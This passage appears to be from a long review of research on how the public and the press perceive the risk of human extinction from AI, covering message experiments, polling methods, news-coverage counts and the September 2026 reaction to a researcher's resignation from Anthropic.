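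In the third experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, but about equal in impact if they happened. This is surprising because the existential outcomes were meant to be catastrophic for humanity, and because participants rated every kind of outcome. Being able to compare outcomes usually makes people more sensitive to scale. Participants may have had similarly strong feelings about both, which would fit the experiments on scope insensitivity. The rating scale also stopped at 10, which may have left too little room to rate existential risks above immediate harms.

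The control group is a weakness, because people who saw no headlines differed from the others in two ways. They had not read about existential risk, and they had not just read five stories about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) avoids this problem by randomly assigning AI experts to read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Any difference between the groups would then have to come from the warnings, not from reading about AI in general.

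Participants in an experiment also answer right after reading, so their answers don't measure the effect of seeing extinction warnings in newspapers for months. They also don't measure the effect on institutions, which find it harder to fund work on two problems than readers find it to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, but notes that the warnings could still influence research funding or the attention of regulators.

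### Why extinction messages may fail to mobilise people

Warnings that change what people believe about AI may still not lead them to demand regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have failed to create this demand because of three features of human psychology.

Mortality avoidance is people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world and dismissing the message. Trippenbach and colleagues think a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then provoke this reaction.

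Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose an AI system can do twice as much every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, it can do 512 times as much as at the start. Someone who expects it to keep gaining only what it gained in the first four months would predict ten times as much, and would find forecasts of rapid progress unrealistic. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a study in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias made this mistake.

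The last is that people have no personal experience to relate the danger to. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they connect it with themselves. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody remembers a takeover by machines. Films provide some images, but they may make the danger seem like a story about superheroes and villains.

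Trippenbach and colleagues describe their use of these theories as "inferential" and say that no direct experiment shows them operating in messages about AI. The theories are also in tension, since mortality avoidance implies that a warning fails because it is too personal, while the self-reference effect implies that it is not personal enough. Both could be true of different people or at different times, but a pair of explanations that covers both possibilities is hard to prove wrong. The self-reference effect is also a finding about memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it.

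Exponential growth bias is a different kind of explanation because it concerns what people expect, not how they feel. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve could be calm for that reason alone. But expecting slower progress is an error only if the growth really is exponential and continues, and a person who expects a slowdown may understand exponential growth perfectly well.

The most direct evidence comes from a message test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked those about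 inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall.

The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can make a theme look weak. This happened with mental health, where a message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often.

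The method also gives only relative results. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last if the others persuaded more. The test measured what people expected to do, since nobody signed a petition during it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, since many thought retraining was their own responsibility. The jobs message may therefore rank first without producing the movement the researchers want.

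The test also doesn't show why existential risk came last. If people were mainly avoiding thoughts of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, but they did better. Doubt that extinction is likely explains this more easily, because people already know that nuclear weapons exist and can kill millions. The paper cites surveys finding that the public considers catastrophe from AI unlikely. To separate doubt from avoidance, the researchers would have needed to ask each person how likely they thought extinction was, then compare people who gave the same answer.

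Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The timing suggests that one identifiable victim interested the public more than a warning about a risk to everyone, much as Alan Kurdi's photograph had drawn attention to refugees. But search counts jump with the news, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches do not necessarily predict lasting involvement.

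Trippenbach and colleagues are less convincing on *The Day After*. They count it among the films that made the public see an issue as more important, and say it succeeded because many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War or had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But the film did not change viewers' policy preferences, so even a film about a danger with a familiar precedent did not have the political effect the researchers hope for.

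The paper has an openly campaigning purpose. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which had surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and picked out jobs and relationships as promising subjects before the message test. The authors accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to press for regulation. They recommend starting with harms that people already recognise, in the hope that safety tests, independent audits and liability rules introduced for those harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that this may not happen, because governments could stop at age limits for chatbots.

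Their conclusion is inconvenient for people who campaign on extinction, which makes it less likely to be wishful thinking, but it does support the strategy Seismic had already chosen. It is also compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline can persuade someone that AI is more dangerous without making her write to her representative.

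## Opinion surveys: how likely, how worrying, how important

A poll for The Argument, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

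Saying that voters "don't care" about AI overstates the poll results, because a voter who puts healthcare and the cost of living first may still care a great deal about AI. Believing in a danger, worrying about it and making it a priority are different things, and polls often measure only one of them.

### Belief, worry and priority

Belief is how likely someone thinks an event is. A typical question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 50 years. Worry is how much the subject troubles someone from day to day, and pollsters can ask how often or how much they worry about it. Priority is how important someone thinks a problem is compared with others. For Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16.

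Many pollsters ask about "concern" instead. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, objected that the answers could reflect how likely people thought this was, how bad they thought it would be, how anxious it made them, or some mixture.

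Rethink Priorities therefore asked 2,444 Americans separate questions in the same month. 28% said they worried a fair amount or more in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and the other 72% worried a little or not at all. The question covered every negative effect, including lost jobs, so the share who regularly worried about extinction was presumably smaller. But Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about anything else, so 28% may not be unusually low.

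Worry has grown since then. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 Americans between February and April 2025 and found that worry had been rising since 2023, although most people still worried little. When YouGov repeated its question later in 2025, more people were concerned than in March. AI has also become a higher priority, but from a low starting point. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026 and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

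A rough calculation from The Argument's figures suggests that voters who expect AI to end humanity may be hardly more likely than others to make it a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without listing AI as a priority, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and listed AI. That is around 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%. Some voters who thought extinction likely may expect it centuries from now, since The Argument's summary mentions no deadline.

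### Five per cent or one in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United States and Britain. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which the institute's research director describes the results.

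The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. The experts had estimated 6% and 3%, and the superforecasters 1% and 0.38%. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have saved effort by asking random people on the internet.

The institute then went back to the graduates and showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes, which is 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.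 Lowering the probability of extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million reduces expected deaths from 400 million to about 530.

The second answers may not be closer to the truth. The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, and people who have just read about lightning deaths may assume that they should give a tiny number. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still available. Karger thinks they may have been badly miscalibrated, or may just have meant that the risk was very low.

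Percentages have the opposite problem. Most people think in whole numbers, and the only whole number below 1 is zero, which means extinction is impossible. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may settle on 1% or 5% because nothing smaller comes to mind. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she thought there was no chance of it, she said it was not zero, but maybe 15%.

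A stated 5% may therefore mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". This casts doubt on the 5% median in Coleman's American samples too, since those respondents may have considered the risk of extinction negligible. They also gave their thresholds for making extinction prevention the highest priority as percentages, so the finding that most people's thresholds were above their own estimates is more reliable than either number. The 5% figure is too unreliable to multiply by the world's population to calculate expected deaths.

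The same problem could affect experts. An employee of the institute argues in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that most of the experts had already thought about the subject, so the format probably influenced them less. That is plausible, but Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tested it. He proposes comparing formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, to see which format gives the most accurate answers.

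*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the institute, adds that people who normally ignore a tiny probability give it too much weight once someone asks about it. If so, a respondent could tell an interviewer the chance is 5% but live as though it were zero, without feeling any contradiction.

### Sliders, buttons and lists

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 people in total. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked a button for a range. Those who clicked a button gave substantially lower answers, perhaps because two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1–5%, which may have made small numbers seem more acceptable.

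People then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments were about the dangers of AI. The other was a decoy with the same introduction, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. On average, people found the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven, though it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy".

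In an earlier survey of Americans that Rethink Priorities describes, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%. But the median was about 15%, meaning that half the respondents gave about that figure or higher. A newspaper could truthfully report either number as the typical answer.

| Survey | Format | What people estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Percentage | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
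| Forecasting Research Institute, same sample | 1 in X, with examples | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Rethink Priorities | Percentage | Extinction from AI by 2100 | about 15% |
| AI Impacts | Text box, slider or buttons | Extinction or disempowerment, if very advanced AI is developed | 11% |

Both the samples and the questions differ, so the format does not explain every gap in the table. For example, college graduates may be more sceptical than the general public. But the gap between the first two rows is by far the largest, and they are the only rows with the same sample and the same outcome.

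Other pollsters ask which causes of extinction are most likely, instead of asking for numerical estimates. In 2023 YouGov let British people choose up to three causes from a list. Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (38%), while 17% chose AI. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick just one cause that year, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans the three-choice question. Again, 55% chose nuclear war, followed by climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%), and AI ranked lower.

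A list can also suggest answers that people would not have thought of themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, asked people to write down three causes themselves, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities used the same method with 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% who mentioned climate change and 42% who mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

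Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while people in YouGov's British poll seem to have chosen about two on average. The extra answers should have raised the 2024 figure for AI, as they probably did for climate change, but it was about half of YouGov's. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but be afraid of looking silly. Either would help explain why the subject seldom comes up in conversation.

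These rankings don't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who thinks every cause is very unlikely can still name three, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 15% may leave it out because nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic all seem more likely.

### Do estimates grow with time?

A 50-year period includes its first ten years, so an estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years should never be lower than an estimate for ten. If the yearly risk stays constant, a person who puts the chance at 1% over ten years should put it at 4.9% over 50 years (1 − 0.99^5) and at 9.6% over a century. Giving 1% for all three periods would mean expecting no risk of extinction after the first decade.

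In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 9% of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. In an earlier YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% thought extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. The share rises as the period gets longer, as it should, although the two polls offered different answer options.

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so we cannot use the formula to check whether the rise is large enough. A person could put the risk at 1% for one period and 4.9% for the other and still call both "slightly likely". Rethink Priorities also asked the same respondents about both periods, which may have reminded them that their answers should differ. In a stricter test, separate groups would each estimate the probability for one period. If people are as insensitive to the number of years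 as the shoppers in Atlanta were to the number of birds, the groups would give nearly the same answer.

A sensible estimate also doesn't have to grow at a constant rate. Karger describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. With a constant yearly risk, 25% by 2100 would grow to about 98% over 1,000 years, and 0.1% to about 1.3%. The worried group evidently expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected it later, though the broader definition probably accounts for some of the sceptics' increase.

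### Polls since September 2026

The newest polls came after a series of public warnings about AI agents escaping control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% is much higher than YouGov's 46% in 2023, but the wording may explain part of the difference. A system that "could potentially threaten" survival might not end the human race, and people who think extinction very unlikely can still agree that the threat is possible.

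Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In a later YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, compared with 46% for AI in 2023. AI is a technology, so the figure for technology in general should have been at least as high. Opinion could have shifted between the surveys, but naming AI probably also makes people think of a particular danger.

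Headlines often present belief as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll that found most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this without being terrified, just as Fiske's respondents believed nuclear war could happen without being terrified of it.

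An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. These answers concern aims within AI policy, so they cannot show how important people consider AI compared with healthcare or crime. Blue Rose Research and The Argument compared AI with other issues, but before the September warnings.

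### Loose numbers, distrust or powerlessness

A woman who says that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone, but rarely thinks about it, may be numb to the danger. She may also not mean 15%. The effects of odds, buttons and an argument about music all suggest that many people's numbers are loose. Their verbal answers can be loose too. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 67% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Android Central (2025) reports a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Opinion may have changed between the polls, and someone who gives each outcome an even chance could call both likely. But a tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests would also produce both majorities.

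The answers still carry some information, however. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also tended to worry more, but worry was more closely related to a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggests that people can picture losing a job more easily than extinction, and may feel more able to do something about it. A simpler explanation is that the question about worry covered all of AI's negative effects, so its answers would naturally match answers about general harm better than answers about extinction.

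Distrust is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because people who disbelieve experts should give low estimates. Distrust cannot by itself explain why someone would give a high estimate but worry little, unless they are repeating a number they have heard and do not believe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such people might dismiss an executive's warning as advertising or doubt his assurances that his product is safe. Doubt about safety seems more common, since 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

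Of the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. This may not mean that people distrust experts. A reader commenting on the post points out that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Anyone who had started at 20% would have had a reason to lower their estimate.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, is an example of someone who feels powerless. He told the pollsters' reporter about the *Terminator* films, then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) likewise describes fatalism about AI among Americans aged 18 to 34. But its main figure, that 27% think they or someone they know lost a job to AI, measures perceived job losses rather than fatalism.

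Polls about policy suggest that people think someone could control the danger. They want the government to act, and Coleman's participants rated governments as much more able than ordinary citizens to reduce the risk of extinction. Feeling personally powerless could explain why someone doesn't write a letter or join a campaign, but it explains less well why they would leave AI off a list of national issues, because the list is about what matters to the country, whether or not they can do anything about it themselves.

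People's own explanations seldom mention it either. One American survey asked whether people agreed with the May 2023 statement, signed by scientists and executives, that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. About 31% of respondents disagreed and wrote down why. Of these, 36% said other problems were more important, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. People are not always aware of their real reasons, and those who agreed with the statement but did nothing about it might have given different ones.

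To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to ask the same people about trust as well as belief, worry and control, and get their estimates in two formats. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Loose numbers | Estimates change greatly with the format, and people who give high percentages worry little more than others |
| Distrust of experts | People who trust scientists less give lower estimates |
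| Powerlessness | Among people with the same estimate, those who think they can do something worry and act more |
| Numbing | Estimates stay high in both formats, but worry is low even among people who think they can do something |

None of the polls described above covers all four subjects. Rethink Priorities also examined whether people are privately alarmed but think nobody else is. It asked respondents what share of Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. In 2023, at least, people slightly overestimated how many others thought extinction was this likely. They may still have misjudged how many others were worried about it, because the question asked only about likelihood.

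## News coverage: counts, newsroom habits and the warnings of September 2026

When pollsters ask people for possible causes of human extinction without showing them a list, few name AI. News coverage may be part of the reason, because people learn about most dangers they have not experienced through the news. Some critics say the press neglects the risk of extinction from AI and others say the press exaggerates it, but few researchers have counted how often news stories mention it.

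### How often the news mentions extinction

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes research on AI discourse at scale as still "relatively small". Much of that research sorts articles by topic or tone. A study of tone counts an alarming article about extinction the same as an alarming one about exam cheating.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, made a more direct count. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that 168 news sites in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harmful effect of AI, summarise each effect, and sort the effects into categories they had settled on after labelling 1,060 effects by hand.

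| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal risks, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as images of child abuse | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

An article could count towards several categories. About 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the AI articles collected, mentioned an existential risk. This category also covers a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, so the share that mentioned extinction itself was probably smaller.

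GPT-4o's labels often differed from the researchers' own. The researchers reported results only for categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases they had found themselves, but in a few of these categories, little more than 60% of its labels were right. The true share of articles about existential risk could be as low as about 4%, if GPT-4o missed none but only 60% of its labels were right, or as high as about 10%, if it missed 30% of them and never used the label wrongly. These limits are rough because the researchers measured errors for separate effects, not for whole articles.

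The sample is also incomplete, because the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on their list. Many were behind paywalls, which is part of the reason, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented. The study period begins almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and a single average over 34 months would not show any surge during that time.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers examined 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries. This time they used a standard list of seven kinds of risk. The list has no separate entry for extinction, which falls under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, but it also includes ordinary malfunctions, so the figure doesn't show how many articles discussed extinction. Within the category, left-wing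 American outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction. The larger study found a similar but modest difference, with existential risks mentioned in 9.1% of articles in right-wing outlets and 6.8% in left-wing ones.

Other studies measure how alarming the coverage is. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) searches articles for frames, which are familiar situations that particular words bring to mind, such as giving a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one frame connected with danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards, and the "warning" frame became up to three times as common. But that frame also covers warnings about things other than extinction. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) doesn't isolate extinction either. It builds an index of anxiety from how far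 newspaper headlines present AI as opaque and acting independently of humans.

Leading American newspapers seem to have been fairly restrained about AI before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analyses 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published in the year before generative AI took off. It finds a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses and current effects than in speculation about the future. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of three newspapers, which found that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme. Such comparisons suggest great danger, but a writer can make them without claiming that everyone will die.

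Both counts by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024, almost two years before the warnings of September 2026. The counts suggest that existential risk was a minor subject in reporting on AI, but a count of articles does not reflect where each one appeared or how many people read it, and it cannot show how much coverage the risk deserved.

### What makes a danger news

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is 10%, and that the risk is constant. The chance on any given day is then about one in 35,000, the same as the day before. A reporter who wants to write about this will struggle when an editor asks what is new, because nothing has happened, so there is no date to give and no witness to interview.

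The Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge described this problem in 1965, in a study of how newspapers choose foreign news. One of their criteria was frequency, meaning how closely the time an event takes matches the time between editions. A murder happens between one day's newspaper and the next, but a dam takes years to build, so newspapers tend to ignore it until it opens. Galtung and Ruge also thought that events were more likely to become news if they were large, negative or unexpected, or if journalists could describe them as the actions of particular people, especially powerful ones.

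Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested and revised this list with British newspapers in 2001, then updated it in 2017. Both their lists include bad news, surprise, magnitude, powerful people and follow-ups to earlier stories, and the later one adds conflict and how readily people will share a story online. The risk of human extinction meets far fewer of these criteria than an actual extinction would. It is bad and large, but it doesn't occur at a particular moment.

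These lists describe what published stories have in common, so they can't show which stories editors rejected, or why. However, Boyer observed that nuclear tests dropped out of the news once they moved underground. This offers some support for the idea that events matter, because the explosions had given newspapers something to report in a way that the growing stockpiles did not.

According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study of the British media found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies supply events such as product launches, which are easy to cover because they have a date, a spokesperson and usually a press release, while people who want coverage of a long-term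 danger have to create an occasion for it.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of scientists and executives signed. CNN's media newsletter complained that the signatories' alarm was "not being echoed with similar urgency" by the press. Most news organisations treated the statement as a routine story, and some major ones had no article about it on their homepages.

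The newsletter suggests that journalists, like everyone else, find it hard to believe that something from a Hollywood film could happen. News values offer another explanation, since the statement was an event for one day but announced no discovery and left little to report the next day. However, CNN's complaint is one journalist's impression, and the newsletter gives no count of articles or homepages.

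It also compares the response to the early weeks of 2020, when newsrooms reported the spread of the coronavirus without grasping what was coming. This looks like a failure in hindsight, but the comparison would be fairer if it included the many reported outbreaks that come to nothing.

### The argument that the press overplays doom

Other people who study the press think it has given extinction far too much attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls a June 2023 *Time* cover that read "The end of humanity", and argues that journalists favour such stories because fear attracts readers. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. A *Financial Times* essay warning about "God-like AI" was the most read story on the newspaper's website that day. A Microsoft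 executive said the story of a *New York Times* reporter's disturbing conversation with a chatbot was among the most read in that newspaper's history.

These examples are anecdotes about successful articles, and people rarely mention the frightening articles that few people read. The chatbot story was also about a machine that tried to break up the reporter's marriage, not about extinction. Rose's comparison is better because one writer covered both sides of the same subject, but it involves only two articles.

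If readers do prefer frightening stories, the public could read a lot about extinction even though the press publishes few articles about it. If each article on existential risk had five times as many readers as an article on any other harm from AI, the existential risk articles, which made up 7.2% of those in the study by Allaham and colleagues, would account for 28% of the reading. Counting articles could easily lead to the opposite conclusion from looking at lists of the most read stories.

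Freethink also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The other 87% did not all predict disaster, since a headline can be neutral or about a lesser harm. Journalists also have better reasons than profit to report bad news. Ryan Heath, who covered AI for Axios, told Freethink that one of the main purposes of news is to hold people to account, and that praising a company for its achievements doesn't do that.

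Some critics object mainly to the lack of detail in the warnings. In *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says he does not understand how people arrive at figures of 10% or 15% without specifying how AI would kill everyone. He argues that people would have to make a long series of decisions along the way, and that most of those decisions are still under human control.

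In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an opinion piece on a campaign group's website, Ioan Marc Jones says that journalists repeat such numbers and seldom ask for evidence. The responses to Coxon's resignation show that some did ask in September 2026, but without a count, nobody can say whether they were typical.

The lack of detail could be a fault in the argument or a result of its subject. A forecaster can expect a much stronger chess player to win without knowing the player's moves. But that confidence rests on many earlier games, and there are no earlier contests between humanity and a superior machine. So it is reasonable to demand a specific pathway to extinction, though no single pathway would determine the total probability, because there may be others.

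Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that a technology capable of destroying civilisation must surely be capable of handling office emails. It helps a company that needs enormous investment if people think its product is that powerful. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real, and thinks a sincere warning can still work as advertising.

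This makes the argument hard to test, because a warning from inside the industry counts as a sales pitch whatever its author intended. The argument also has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Critics also disagree about the effect of fear. Serazio thinks it sells AI, while Ravindran says in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026) that Western companies spread it to scare other countries away from using AI, so that they keep their lead.

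Critics also disagree about where the story came from. The subtitle of Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Freethink traces it to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around writers such as Yudkowsky, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with charitable money. A few very rich donors paid for much of the movements' work on AI. The two accounts overlap, because some founders of AI companies read the same writers. But Yudkowsky was publishing on the subject in 2008, long before any company was selling chatbots, so advertising cannot explain how the idea began.

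Coverage of extinction could also displace other subjects. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments and researchers have limited attention and should not give much of it to a remote possibility. Hoes and Gilardi found no such displacement among individual readers, but a newspaper's front page has a fixed size, so a story about extinction takes the place of another.

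### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 7 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for what AI was becoming. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as one of a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked for three years on the first stage of training language models, but TechSpot reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in July 2026, so he had been an Anthropic employee for only about two months.

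Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in this reply and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, posted in a personal capacity, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

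Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Zeteo reported that by Wednesday evening Coxon was explaining his fears to Anderson Cooper on CNN, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate. The Daily Wire, which was hostile to Coxon, complained that he had appeared on almost every television channel. Newspapers ran explainers such as Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026). The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

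Forlini covers AI for *Fortune*. When the story reached a group chat she shares with journalists who don't cover AI, an arts reporter asked what people were supposed to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini found no answer in Coxon's post. He proposed no legislation, named no project that a company should stop and included no documents showing that anyone had ignored a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear without proof, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck pointed out that he had not revealed any secret wrongdoing. Forlini still thought the post had some value, partly because Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares and partly because it might make other researchers more willing to speak.

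The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Their replies included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian summary of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated, because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

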